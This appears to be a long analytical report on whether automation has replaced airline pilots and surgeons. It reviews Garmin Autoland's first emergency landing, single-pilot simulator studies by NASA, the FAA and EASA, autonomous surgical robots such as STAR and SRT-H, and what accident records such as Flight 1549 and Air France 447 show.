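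### An aircraft that landed itself in an emergency

On December 20, 2025, Garmin's Autoland system safely landed a small aircraft in an emergency at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*). Autoland, which is made for small aircraft, takes over if the pilot cannot fly. It chooses an airport, flies there and lands, whereas airliners' automatic landing systems work only after the crew has picked the runway and set up the approach. Garmin confirmed that this landing was Autoland's first use in a real emergency.

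The aircraft was a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air built in 1984. According to King Air Magazine, Blackhawk Aerospace had fitted the system that February. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control (ABC News, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025). Two pilots and no passengers were aboard.

FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* explains that the pilots were conscious when Autoland took control. The cabin had lost pressure at 23,000 feet, where the air is too thin for people to stay alert for long, and the system switched itself on. After some confusion, the pilots decided to leave it on and watch it because the flying conditions were complex. According to Thurber, the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet.

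The landing is good evidence of capability, because the system handled an emergency on an ordinary working aircraft from cruising altitude to the runway, including decisions that pilots normally make. But a single success cannot show how often the system would fail. The pilots could also have taken over, so the flight did not test the case Garmin designed the system for, in which nobody aboard can fly.

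The system was first used in an emergency about five years after it was certified. It replaced no pilots in that time, because it stays unused while a pilot is flying. Allerton had imagined keeping a pilot aboard as a last resort in case the computers failed, but in this aircraft the computer was the last resort.

### Flying with nobody aboard

Some aircraft do fly with no pilot aboard, and armed forces have used them most. The US Air Force's Reaper drone, for example, watches and attacks ground targets while a pilot and a sensor operator control it from a ground station, sometimes on another continent. The crew is out of danger but is still needed to operate the aircraft.

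Congress's goal of making a third of the deep-strike fleet unmanned by 2010 failed. All American bombers still had crews that year.

Civilian drones created a new kind of pilot. In the United States, people who fly drones for business need a remote pilot certificate, and FLYING found that the number of holders was approaching the number of all other licensed pilots, excluding students. The FAA counted 517,233 of those other pilots in 2025 and leaves remote pilots out of its totals. Many remote pilots probably fly only occasionally, to photograph a roof or a field, so the certificates do not represent half a million jobs. Still, drones brought the largest change since 2003 in who flies aircraft, and they increased the number of pilots.

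Drones also carry cargo and, in a few places, passengers. The American company Zipline started delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda by drone in 2016. In October 2023 China's aviation regulator certified a pilotless two-seat passenger aircraft, made by the Chinese company EHang, for short flights that staff supervise from the ground. Pilotless passenger flight arrived within twenty years of Brain's essay, but in an aircraft that looks like a large drone and does not do an airliner's work. On a short fixed route, a two-seater encounters far fewer unexpected situations than a Boeing 757 flying to San Juan.

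### Cutting without a surgeon's hand

In a few operations, a machine now does a step that a surgeon once did, or might have done, by hand. The most familiar example is laser eye surgery. The surgeon measures the eye and approves a plan, and the laser then reshapes the cornea in a programmed pattern, adjusting its aim when the eye moves. Ophthalmologists were already performing this surgery before 2003.

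A newer example, on a soft organ, is Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate that US regulators cleared in 2017. The surgeon marks on an ultrasound image which tissue to remove. A robot then removes it with a jet of water, and the surgeon can stop the robot at any time.

Both are automation, like Robodoc's milling of the thighbone. The prostate treatment goes further than anything the Stanford researchers could point to in 2004 because the tissue is soft, although the prostate stays in roughly the same place and the machine does not have to sew anything up. At the end of 2026, surgeons still planned and supervised the operations in which such machines cut, and did the rest of the work by hand or at a console.

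### How the forecasts did

Brain's forecast that a $500 game machine would do ten trillion operations a second in 2020 was almost exactly right. Sony's PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020 for $499, and its graphics chip could do about that many. Brain also expected the machine to have a terabyte of memory and at least a petabyte of storage, but the PlayStation 5 had about a sixtieth of that memory and less than a thousandth of that storage.

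So the processing power arrived on time and airline pilots still kept their jobs, which means a lack of computing power was not the reason they kept them. This is stronger evidence against Brain's argument than if computers had improved more slowly than he expected, because a defender could then have said that the reasoning was sound and only the date was wrong.

The table below compares the forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2026. "Missed" means the date passed without the event. "Hedged" marks a claim that something may or could happen, which is too vague to score because it allows for either outcome. Claims without dates are also too vague to score. "No claim" means the forecaster did not address the question. The table leaves out the Robotic Nation story in which the last airline pilot is gone by 2015, because it was fiction.

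Only one unhedged forecast that people would lose their jobs had passed its date by the end of 2026, and it failed. Robotic Nation predicted that pilots would lose theirs by 2023 at the latest, but airlines employed far more pilots that year than in 2011. Allerton was right that older fighters would still be flying in 2025.

| Forecast | Capability | Deployment | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 2003: pilots eliminated "as early as 2015" | Too vague: no date | Too vague: hedged | Too vague: hedged, and had not happened by 2026 |
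| Robotic Nation, 2003: autopilots replace pilots by 2013–2023 | Missed: no autopilot could do the whole job | Missed | Missed |
| Robotic Nation, 2003: robots displace surgeons | Too vague: no date | Too vague: no date | Too vague: no date |
| Brain, 2003: robots fly the planes by 2055 | Not due | Not due | Not due |
| Brain, 2003: a $500 game machine does ten trillion operations a second in 2020 | Met | Met | No claim |
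| Allerton in Learmount, around 2000: new aircraft designs in 2025 may have no pilots | Not due: software good enough by about 2025–2030 | Too vague: hedged, and no new airliner did | No claim about existing airliners |
| Airline Business, mid-1990s: no pilotless flight in the cockpit of 2005 | No claim | Met | Met |
| US Congress: a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 | No claim | Missed, though it was a goal | No claim |
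| BT, 2005: most fighters and bombers remotely flown by 2013–2017 | No claim | Too vague: hedged, and had not happened by 2026 | No claim |
| Satava, around 2006: only the patient in the operating room by about 2011 | No claim | Too vague: hedged, and did not happen | Too vague: hedged, and nurses and assistants stayed |
| Satava, around 2006: biotechnology may put surgeons out of business by 2026–2031 | Not due | Not due | Not due, and hedged |

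## Experiments with fewer pilots and with robots that operate alone

Employment figures show that airlines kept their pilots and hospitals kept their surgeons, but not whether machines could have done the work. Researchers have tested that more directly. In flight simulators, they had one pilot instead of two handle an equipment failure. In laboratories, they had robots cut and stitch animal tissue with no surgeon at the controls.

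### One pilot or two between Denver and Albuquerque

NASA and the FAA ran the most detailed comparison of crews, using a Boeing 737-800 simulator in Oklahoma City. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* that they wanted the comparison because nobody had figures on how many accidents crews prevent. Brain's and Allerton's case for removing pilots lacked these figures.

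Thirty-six pilots from five airlines took part, in 18 crews of a captain and a first officer. Over two days they flew from Denver to Albuquerque, first without trouble and then with six different failures. For each failure, six crews had both pilots on duty. In another six, the captain rested with sight and sound blocked and could return only after two minutes. In the remaining six, one pilot flew alone until landing. The cockpit was standard, with no new equipment to make up for the missing pilot.

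One failure was a leak that emptied one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems and disconnected the autopilot in use, though a second autopilot still worked. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes two lone pilots who lost track of what the aircraft was doing. A captain who meant to hold altitude selected the wrong mode, and the aircraft dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. A first officer worked through checklists for almost ten minutes before switching on the second autopilot, and in that time the aircraft descended 12,000 feet with nobody actively flying it. Controllers had already cleared that descent, so it did no harm. All 18 runs ended in a safe landing at Albuquerque.

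In another failure, the shaft that drives one of the generators broke. The correct checklist has pilots disconnect the drive before it can damage the generator further or start a fire. But the failure lit up many warnings at once, and Kramer, Etherington and colleagues found in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* that many crews chose a different checklist. One pilot working alone was so busy flying and talking to controllers that he ran no checklist at all. The units that pressurize the cabin also kept shutting down, and seven of the 18 runs ended with a loss of cabin pressure. Pilots put on their oxygen masks in only two of those seven.

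The loss of both generators was the hardest of the three. The cockpit went dark, the autopilot stopped working permanently, and the battery could run the main instruments for only about 30 minutes. The pilots had to fly by hand at night through storms. All six lone pilots turned back to Denver, where there were thunderstorms and cloud down to 500 feet, without checking for better weather nearby. Three of the six full crews landed at Grand Junction, where the cloud base was at 10,000 feet. One lone pilot forgot to extend the flaps, touched down at 200 knots, about 60 knots too fast, and ran off the side of the runway before getting back onto it. A crew whose captain had been resting also ran off the runway, after a very hard landing.

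| Failure and measure | Two pilots | Captain resting, then recalled | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak: average time to start the right checklist | 0.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes, including the two-minute delay | 2.9 minutes |
| Broken drive shaft: ran the right checklist | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Broken drive shaft: lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Both generators lost: landed at the airport with the best weather | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
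| Both generators lost: ran off the runway | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Both generators lost: workload of the pilot flying, from 0 to 100 | 64 | 65 | 74 |

Two pilots did better in most rows, but with six runs in each group, many of the differences reflect the results of one or two crews. The difference was statistically significant for time to start the checklist but not for workload. In two early generator runs, the controller failed to mention Grand Junction as the script required, which may have led some crews to miss the better choice.

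*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarizes the results across all six failures. Lone pilots had a significantly higher workload, dropped tasks to cope, and made more errors than the crews with a resting captain. The researchers credited two-pilot crews with "four hands, four eyes and two brains". Two of the flights ran off the runway, but the researchers wrote that every crew and every lone pilot landed safely.

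The pilots rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong. Their jobs were at stake, so the checklist times and landings are better evidence than the ratings. But all of this evidence comes from a cockpit designed for two people. Pilots flying alone might do better in a cockpit designed for one person, and the researchers collected the data partly to help engineers design it.

NASA also tried replacing the second pilot with someone on the ground. In work described in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, a ground operator who had been looking after several flights handed the others off and gave full attention to the one in trouble. The researchers had suspected that an operator joining partway through would be slow to understand the situation, but they found no evidence of this when the operator had suitable displays. But help from the ground depends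 on a radio link, and crews who lost both generators also lost one of their radios. Some considered calling their airline but decided against it because they would have had to stop listening to air traffic control.

### One pilot asleep during cruise

Aircraft manufacturers proposed a smaller step to EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. In a reduced-crew operation, both pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and landing, but one would sleep during part of the cruise while the other flew. This would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centers, NLR and DLR, to find out whether it could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout.

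In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich for the first of two experiments described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025). The captain left the cockpit while the other pilot flew. In one scenario, a passenger on a flight to Buenos Aires slowly became more ill, with no obvious moment to call the captain. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. A recalled captain was back in the cockpit within about two minutes, but was not supposed to act or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

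Most of the pilots flying alone could manage the medical emergency, and their median mental workload rating was 4 on a ten-point scale. During the hydraulic failure, three of the nine gave ratings between 8 and 10, while one gave ratings close to zero. One pilot chose a diversion airport that was closed and realized it only while explaining the choice to the captain. Another accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed because a second warning went off.

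Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, so every nearby runway looked too short. They flew on for about an hour to London, although the aircraft's warning system displayed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether this was a mistake or a deliberate choice of a longer runway. No crew faced the same failures with both pilots in the cockpit from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether a full crew would have made fewer errors.

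In the medical scenario, five of the nine captains started helping before the 15 minutes were up, and six did so in the hydraulic one. Several pilots called the 15-minute rule artificial. These captains had spent the rest period in a briefing room or at a coffee bar and had not slept. A captain who had just woken up might be just as eager to help but less fit to do it. Some first officers also said that on a real flight they would worry about waking the captain without good reason, a pressure the simulator could not reproduce.

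In the second experiment, pilots were allowed to sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6*, planned for ten crews to fly two sessions each in an Airbus A320 simulator, but recruitment was difficult and only five crews flew, for one session each. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m., and at 6:30 a.m. the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity.

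For three of the crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes later, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire within three minutes. For the other two crews, the fire started 40 minutes after the first officer's rest had ended as planned. Both groups carried out the emergency steps about equally fast. But one of the three woken first officers did not feel fit to act, so the captain did everything alone, with more effort. With so few crews, only a very large effect of sleep would have shown up. Pilots also rehearse engine fires often, and waking up suddenly may harm judgment more than it harms a practiced drill.

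Zon and Roelen's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) combined these experiments with a survey, interviews and earlier research. It reports that 80 percent of the crews in the sleep experiment had high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Starting in the middle of the night probably added to the fatigue, but long flights often cross the night too.

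Their report identifies three main problems:

- **Incapacitation.** In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and 90 seconds on average. A colleague can see sweating or an odd control input and ask a question. No available sensor does this as well, and software that looks for odd inputs has little to go on in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes or so, but they would often be too late, and many cargo flights have none.
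- **Waking up.** Impaired thinking can last up to 35 minutes after sleep, and people judge their own recovery badly. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask.
- **Cross-checking.** Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for a second pilot who questions a decision.

They also raised the problem of toilet breaks. The planned rest periods lasted up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the cockpit to a colleague who had just woken up.

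AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that Zon and Roelen concluded nobody could yet show that reduced crews would be as safe as current ones, and that EASA decided the idea needed more research and new technology. They did not find that reduced crews are dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to monitor the pilot or brief the one returning from rest, so nobody outside those companies could judge them. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue that data from today's long-haul crews, who take turns resting, are not valid for predicting how a pilot copes with hours alone at the controls.

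### Flights with the crew's hands off the controls

In 2008 the British company BAE Systems flew a Jetstream, a small twin-engine airliner, without human intervention while a crew sat aboard. Brain was about right on the narrow point that aircraft would soon be able to do this.

Airbus later did something similar with a much larger aircraft, the A350. FLYER, a British aviation magazine, describes the plane taxiing, taking off and landing by itself while the two pilots' hands hovered over the controls. Airbus finished these tests in 2020, with six flights of five takeoffs and landings each. The system used cameras to find the runway, whereas ordinary automatic landing needs radio beams from the ground.

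A demonstration like this shows that the equipment can do the task at least once, under conditions that the engineers chose, including the day and the route. It doesn't show what would have happened without the crew. If nobody touched the controls, the system may have handled every problem, or there may have been none. The engineers could also have postponed the flight for bad weather or a faulty sensor, which an airline with a full schedule has much less freedom to do.

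A small number of successful flights is also weak evidence of safety. A system that failed on one landing in ten would be disastrous for an airline, but it would still complete 30 landings without a failure about 4 percent of the time. Thirty perfect landings therefore rule out only very bad systems. Proving that a system is as safe as an airline crew would take many millions of failure-free flights.

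BAE flew a Jetstream again in 2013, this time for 500 miles through ordinary British airspace, from Lancashire to Inverness. Pilots aboard took off and landed, and a pilot on the ground commanded the aircraft in between. The flight tested remote control more than autonomy, and it used more pilots than an ordinary flight.

### An operating room with only the patient inside

In surgery, the first large experiment aimed to replace the staff around the surgeon. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the Trauma Pod program in 2005 to develop a mobile unit that could stabilize a wounded soldier near the battlefield with no medical staff inside. Around 2006, Satava forecast much the same thing, an operating room with only the patient in it.

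A team led by the research institute SRI International built the first version around a da Vinci robot. A surgeon operated the robot from outside the room, and other machines did the nurses' work. A robotic arm changed the instruments, another system handed over supplies, and software counted what the surgeon had used. In a demonstration on a dummy patient, the machines delivered tools and supplies at least as fast as nurses would have.

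By 2007, robots could fetch a known tool from a known rack, which is a well-defined task. The project left cutting and stitching to the surgeon. The dummy did not bleed or breathe, so the demonstration gave little evidence of how the robots would perform with wounded people.

### Stitching a pig's intestine

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the first serious attempt at soft-tissue surgery without a surgeon's hands. Its task was to join two cut ends of intestine, an operation called an anastomosis. This is difficult because the tissue is slippery and moves, and a single gap between stitches can let the intestine leak into the abdomen.

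In the 2016 version, surgeons opened the pig's abdomen, exposed the intestine and put small fluorescent markers on it. One camera followed the markers in near-infrared light, which kept them visible even under blood, while another measured the tissue in three dimensions. Software used these measurements to work out where each stitch should go, and a robotic arm with a motorized sewing tool placed the stitches. The software updated the positions as the tissue moved, and a force sensor helped the arm pull the thread evenly.

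The robot operated on four living pigs, and all of them recovered. A person made small adjustments to about 40 percent of the stitches. The robot took up to an hour, while a surgeon sewing by hand took less than ten minutes. But in tests on intestine outside the body, its stitches were more even than those of experienced surgeons, and the joins withstood more pressure before leaking.

The 2022 version did the same job by keyhole surgery, where the camera has a worse view and the tools have less room. According to the review *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, a neural network found where the join should start and end, and the system then positioned the sewing tool by itself. The software also proposed stitching plans, and the operator chose one. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* puts STAR at the third of five levels of autonomy because a person has to approve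 the plan before the robot carries it out. According to that review, no system has reached the fifth level, at which a robot would operate without human help.

The robot again operated on four pigs. According to another review, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, it placed 66 percent of the stitches correctly at the first attempt. If a join needs 20 stitches and each independently has a 66 percent chance of being right the first time, the chance that none will need correcting is less than one in 3,000. An autonomous surgical robot therefore has to be good at noticing and fixing its errors, because it will make some in almost every operation.

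Still, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review of robots in chest surgery, reports that STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced and sized than those of expert surgeons. But its designers had built it to sew evenly. The experiment did not test whether it could judge if the two ends had enough blood supply to heal, or decide how to stop unexpected bleeding, as surgeons do.

### Learning to remove a gallbladder

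STAR's engineers wrote most of its procedure into the software. By 2025 researchers had another method, which was to train a neural network on recordings of people doing the work. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, used it for part of a gallbladder removal, one of the most common keyhole operations. Their team included Axel Krieger, who created STAR.

A duct and an artery connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The surgeon closes each with small clips and cuts between the clips, in a sequence of 17 tasks such as gripping the tissue, placing a clip and bringing in the scissors. The researchers recorded people performing these tasks on pig organs with a da Vinci robot and trained two networks on the recordings.

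The first network uses the camera images to choose the next step, which it puts into words. The second turns those words and the images into movements of the robot's arms. The first network can also issue a correction, such as moving an arm a little to the left when a grip has missed. This gives the system a way to recover from small errors. Such errors matter in a system that learns by imitation because one slightly wrong movement can lead to a position that no recording covered, and the next movement is then likely to be worse.

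The robot had not trained on any of the eight gallbladders in the main test, but it completed the clipping and cutting on all of them without human correction. *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins, and Optosurgical Operate on Animal Organs* notes that people still gave it routine help. It worked more slowly than an expert surgeon.

SRT-H's eight successes on eight gallbladders are not directly comparable with STAR's 66 percent. STAR's figure is the share of stitches that succeeded on the first attempt, while SRT-H could miss and try again as long as it finished. STAR also operated on living pigs, whereas SRT-H worked on gallbladders from dead pigs, which did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight gallbladders are too few to rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed on three in ten would still succeed on eight in a row about 6 percent of the time.

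The test also left out much of the operation, because Kim and colleagues automated only a well-defined part in the middle. Before the clipping, a surgeon has to free the duct and the artery from the surrounding fat and scar tissue and make sure they are the right ones, since cutting the main bile duct by mistake is one of the most serious errors in this operation. After the clipping, the surgeon has to peel the gallbladder off the liver.

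### Work in 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have worked on smaller tasks and on better training data. *SutureBot* (2025) provides a standard test for comparing robots that stitch on their own. *SurgVIL* (2026) trains surgical robots on openly available videos of operations, because surgeons have already filmed a large number of them, while recordings made on a particular robot are slow and expensive to collect. A US government health research agency funded the work.

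*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) has a more modest goal. Its robot follows the surgeon's thread during stitching, a job usually done by an assistant. The researchers call this a feasible target for robots that learn by imitation. As with the Trauma Pod, the surgeon stays and the robot does some of the assisting.

Robots have also worked on patients, mostly on tissue that keeps its shape. In 2024 the American company Perceptive announced that its robot had cut a patient's tooth to fit a crown, following a three-dimensional scan. A tooth, like the thighbones Robodoc cut, does not deform under the tool. Aquablation is an exception because the prostate is soft. The 2026 chest surgery review still calls STAR's operations on four pigs the most advanced preclinical example of a robot working on its own. For the chest, it suggests starting with tasks such as positioning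 the camera or holding tissue aside, because the lungs move and large blood vessels lie close by.

### Why the two forecasts failed at different stages

Machines could handle routine flying early on, as the autopilots of 2003 and BAE's Jetstream had shown. But they could not do the rest of the pilot's job, such as dealing with a dark cockpit over the Rocky Mountains or noticing that a colleague has fallen ill. The forecast that pilots would disappear failed because a machine must be able to handle every flight, not only ordinary ones, before it can replace them. *Single-Pilot Airline Operations*, a review of plans for airliners with one pilot, makes a similar point in its subtitle, which says that designing the aircraft "may be the easy part".

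The forecast about surgeons failed because nobody could offer hospitals a machine that did a surgeon's work, so hospitals never had to decide whether to replace surgeons. Thirteen years after Brain wrote that robotic surgeons would displace human ones, a robot could stitch a pig's intestine together, but people had to prepare the tissue and correct some of the stitches. Nine years after that, a robot could do the middle part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs.

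One reason for the difference is that aviation could change the surroundings to suit the machine. Airports installed radio transmitters beside the runways, and controllers kept other aircraft out of the way. Surgeons can do much less of this. STAR's fluorescent markers were an attempt, but people had to put them in place. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, compares the instrument to a car and the patient's anatomy to a road, and argues that the anatomy causes most of the difficulty. Anatomy differs between patients, organs can look alike to a camera, and breathing and digestion keep moving them. The review adds that researchers had concentrated almost entirely on the instruments and techniques.

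The two sets of experiments are also biased in opposite directions. The flight researchers deliberately made conditions difficult. Etherington and colleagues called their generator failure a worst case because it combined a broken backup generator, bad weather, mountains and darkness. Their results show how crews cope with such a failure but not how often it happens, so they cannot be turned into an accident rate. Lone pilots would probably do better on an average flight than they did in the simulator. The surgical researchers avoided complications by using healthy animals, prepared tissue or dead organs, so their robots would probably do worse on an average patient than they did in the laboratory.

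## Accident and malfunction records: the rare events a machine must handle

The simulator researchers chose which failures their pilots would face. Records from ordinary flights and operations better show what goes wrong and how often. We can also use them to check the main argument for replacing pilots. Brain and Allerton both argued that people cause most accidents, so removing them would prevent most accidents.

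### What the human-error figure counts

Allerton's figure for human error, 70 to 80 percent of accidents, is similar to other estimates. *The Role Of Human Factors In Improving Safety*, a Boeing text reposted by SmartCockpit, calls human error a primary contributor to more than 70 percent of the accidents that destroy airliners. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, NASA, 2019) mentions a figure of up to 80 percent. The FAA's *Risk Management Handbook* attributes about 85 percent to "pilot error", but that figure covers all aviation, including private pilots in small aircraft, who crash far more often than airlines do.

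None of these numbers is the share of accidents that removing pilots would prevent. Pilots do not make all the errors. The Boeing text also mentions mistakes by mechanics and air traffic controllers, and a pilotless airliner would still need both, as well as programmers. Accidents also usually have several causes. If a sensor breaks and the crew responds wrongly, investigators will list human error, but the sensor would have broken without a crew too.

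Accident files also leave out the flights that crews saved, a bigger problem that Brain and Allerton overlooked. Holbrook and colleagues compare this to a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. In the Second World War, the Allies wanted to armor their planes where those returning from missions had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to armor the parts without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite sample, the few aircraft that did not come back.

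Crews rarely record their successes. Pilots and controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that they saw adapting to disturbances as part of the job, not as something to report. In recorded flight data, the researchers found an aircraft that was on course to be too fast at 1,000 feet until the pilots reset its speed. An accident file would never include this flight because nothing went wrong.

Only one flight in ten goes the way the pilots first programmed it, according to the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written for the FAA by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots. But most of the changes are probably as simple as a new altitude from a controller, which software could handle, so the figure doesn't measure how often pilots rescue a flight.

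Some strong evidence supports removing pilots. In March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Investigators called it a "deliberate and planned action", according to Flight Safety Foundation's *President's Message*. AP's *After Alps crash, some experts ponder flights without pilots* (2015) describes how the crash revived the idea of pilotless jets, or of letting people on the ground take over from a rogue pilot. An autopilot would not choose to crash a plane, but the copilot could do this only because he was alone in the cockpit, so the crash is also evidence against flying with one pilot.

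### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

People who defend two-pilot crews say that 20 percent of flights have a malfunction, citing the working group's 2013 report. The figure is the share of 9,155 normal flights around the world on which trained observers in the cockpit noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat. The observers also noted how the crews responded.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group defined "malfunction" and "threat" broadly. A malfunction was equipment that fails or works improperly, and a threat was something that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce its safety margins. A faulty backup radio or an engine fire could meet both definitions. The group did not break down its total by severity, so the total does not show how many flights would have ended badly without a crew.

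The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in 2019 that 20 percent of flights have malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", and *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) says pilots "must intervene" on about that share. Adams's magazine article *The future of flight*, from around 2018, attributes the number to NASA. The stronger wording has some basis, since the working group did write that crews have to deal with malfunctions, but that may only mean reading a checklist and carrying on. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) stays closer to the original, describing malfunctions as a threat on 20 percent of normal flights. It also cites a 2017 update of the group's work.

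The working group also looked at 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, which are serious events short of an accident. Malfunctions played a part in 15 percent of the accidents and more than half of the incidents. This fits the group's interpretation of the incidents, that crews usually stop a malfunction from becoming an accident. But both samples are small, and the group picked only events that involved controlling the flight path. The malfunctions it lists for the accidents are mostly faults in the automation, such as an autopilot that pushed the nose down during an automatic landing, and a different selection of accidents would have given a different list.

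Even without knowing how serious the malfunctions were, we can estimate how reliably a machine would have to handle them. Holbrook and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident on a commercial jet at 2 in 10 million flights. If a fifth of flights have a malfunction, then 10 million flights include 2 million with one. If a machine mishandled the malfunction and caused a fatal accident on one in a million of those flights, it would add two accidents, doubling the current rate. Most malfunctions would probably not kill anyone, whether a person or a machine was flying, but the machine would have to recognize the ones that could and handle nearly all of them correctly.

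### A bet about emergencies

These malfunctions belong to what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. People were already arguing about the long tail in 2002, when Craig Mundie, a Microsoft executive, bet Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google, $2,000 that passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030. According to Adams, Mundie reasoned that computers would be about 4,000 times more powerful by then. Schmidt replied that pilots' training in emergencies, such as an engine failing just as the aircraft lifts off, would not carry over to machines.

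Mundie's reasoning resembled Brain's, and the bet still has several years to run. Schmidt's example, engine failure at takeoff, was weak because engineers understand these failures well and pilots rehearse them constantly, which makes them good candidates for automation. Failures that nobody has rehearsed are harder to automate.

### Failures that crews worked around

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about two minutes after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at less than 3,000 feet, and the pilots had about three and a half minutes before the Airbus A320 came down. Their checklist for losing both engines was designed for a much higher altitude, and they completed only about a third of it. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived.

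The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that choosing the river over an airport "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". In simulators, pilots who turned toward an airport at once reached a runway in eight of fifteen attempts. In one further attempt, investigators added a 35-second delay for the crew to understand what had happened and decide what to do, and that attempt failed.

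This can also be an argument for the machine, since a computer would not need 35 seconds to decide. It might have worked out the glide path immediately and made it back to LaGuardia. But somebody would have had to program it for a double engine failure just after takeoff, and the manufacturer had not written a checklist for that. Sullenberger, the captain, chose the river, and the aircraft's computers made the landing safer by keeping the plane from flying too slowly and stalling.

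Qantas Flight 32 was hard to handle because so many things failed. In November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 burst shortly after the plane left Singapore. A badly made oil pipe had caused a fire, a disc inside the engine broke apart, and fragments cut through the wing and its wiring. Dozens of warnings appeared, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures. The pilots had lost some roll control. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) reports that they set the two outer engines to equal thrust and used an inner one to control speed. They landed back in Singapore with nobody hurt.

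Five pilots were in the cockpit that day, two of them to assess the others, so the flight doesn't show what an ordinary crew of two would have managed. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, told Adams that, despite such emergencies, pilotless airliners would eventually be built, perhaps by 2040.

In 1988 the cabin roof of an Aloha Airlines jet tore off in flight, and the noise was so loud that the pilots had to use hand signals. They noticed that the aircraft became harder to control below 170 knots, so they kept to that speed for the landing. No checklist covered any of this. Sarter and colleagues studied 14 accidents like this one. They sort the difficult cases into hidden flaws that surface in flight, problems that engineers thought impossible or very unlikely, and floods of alarms. They expect these cases to require pilots for the foreseeable future.

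However, they picked the accidents because a crew had prevented something worse, so the sample is as one-sided as a collection of pilot errors. They also compared similar emergencies that ended differently, including TransAsia Airways Flight 235. In that 2015 crash in Taiwan, one engine lost power, the captain shut down the working one, and 43 people died. A machine might well have done better. Neither kind of case gives a rate, so these cases cannot show whether crews save more flights than they lose.

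### When the automation gives up or gets it wrong

In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic at night. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot switched off. The captain was resting, and the two copilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, with less protection from the aircraft's computers than usual. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but the pilots never recognized the stall. The aircraft fell into the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people aboard.

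An accident file can fairly list this as pilot error, because keeping the nose and the thrust roughly where they were would probably have been enough. But the crew had to take over without warning and with false readings, although the aircraft itself still worked. Sarter and colleagues describe how surprise narrows people's attention, confuses them and makes procedures hard to remember. In one simulator study they cite, startled pilots took about five seconds longer to break off a landing, and experience made no difference. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also found that in more than half of its 26 accidents, the pilots had become so little involved in the flying that they were not ready to take control.

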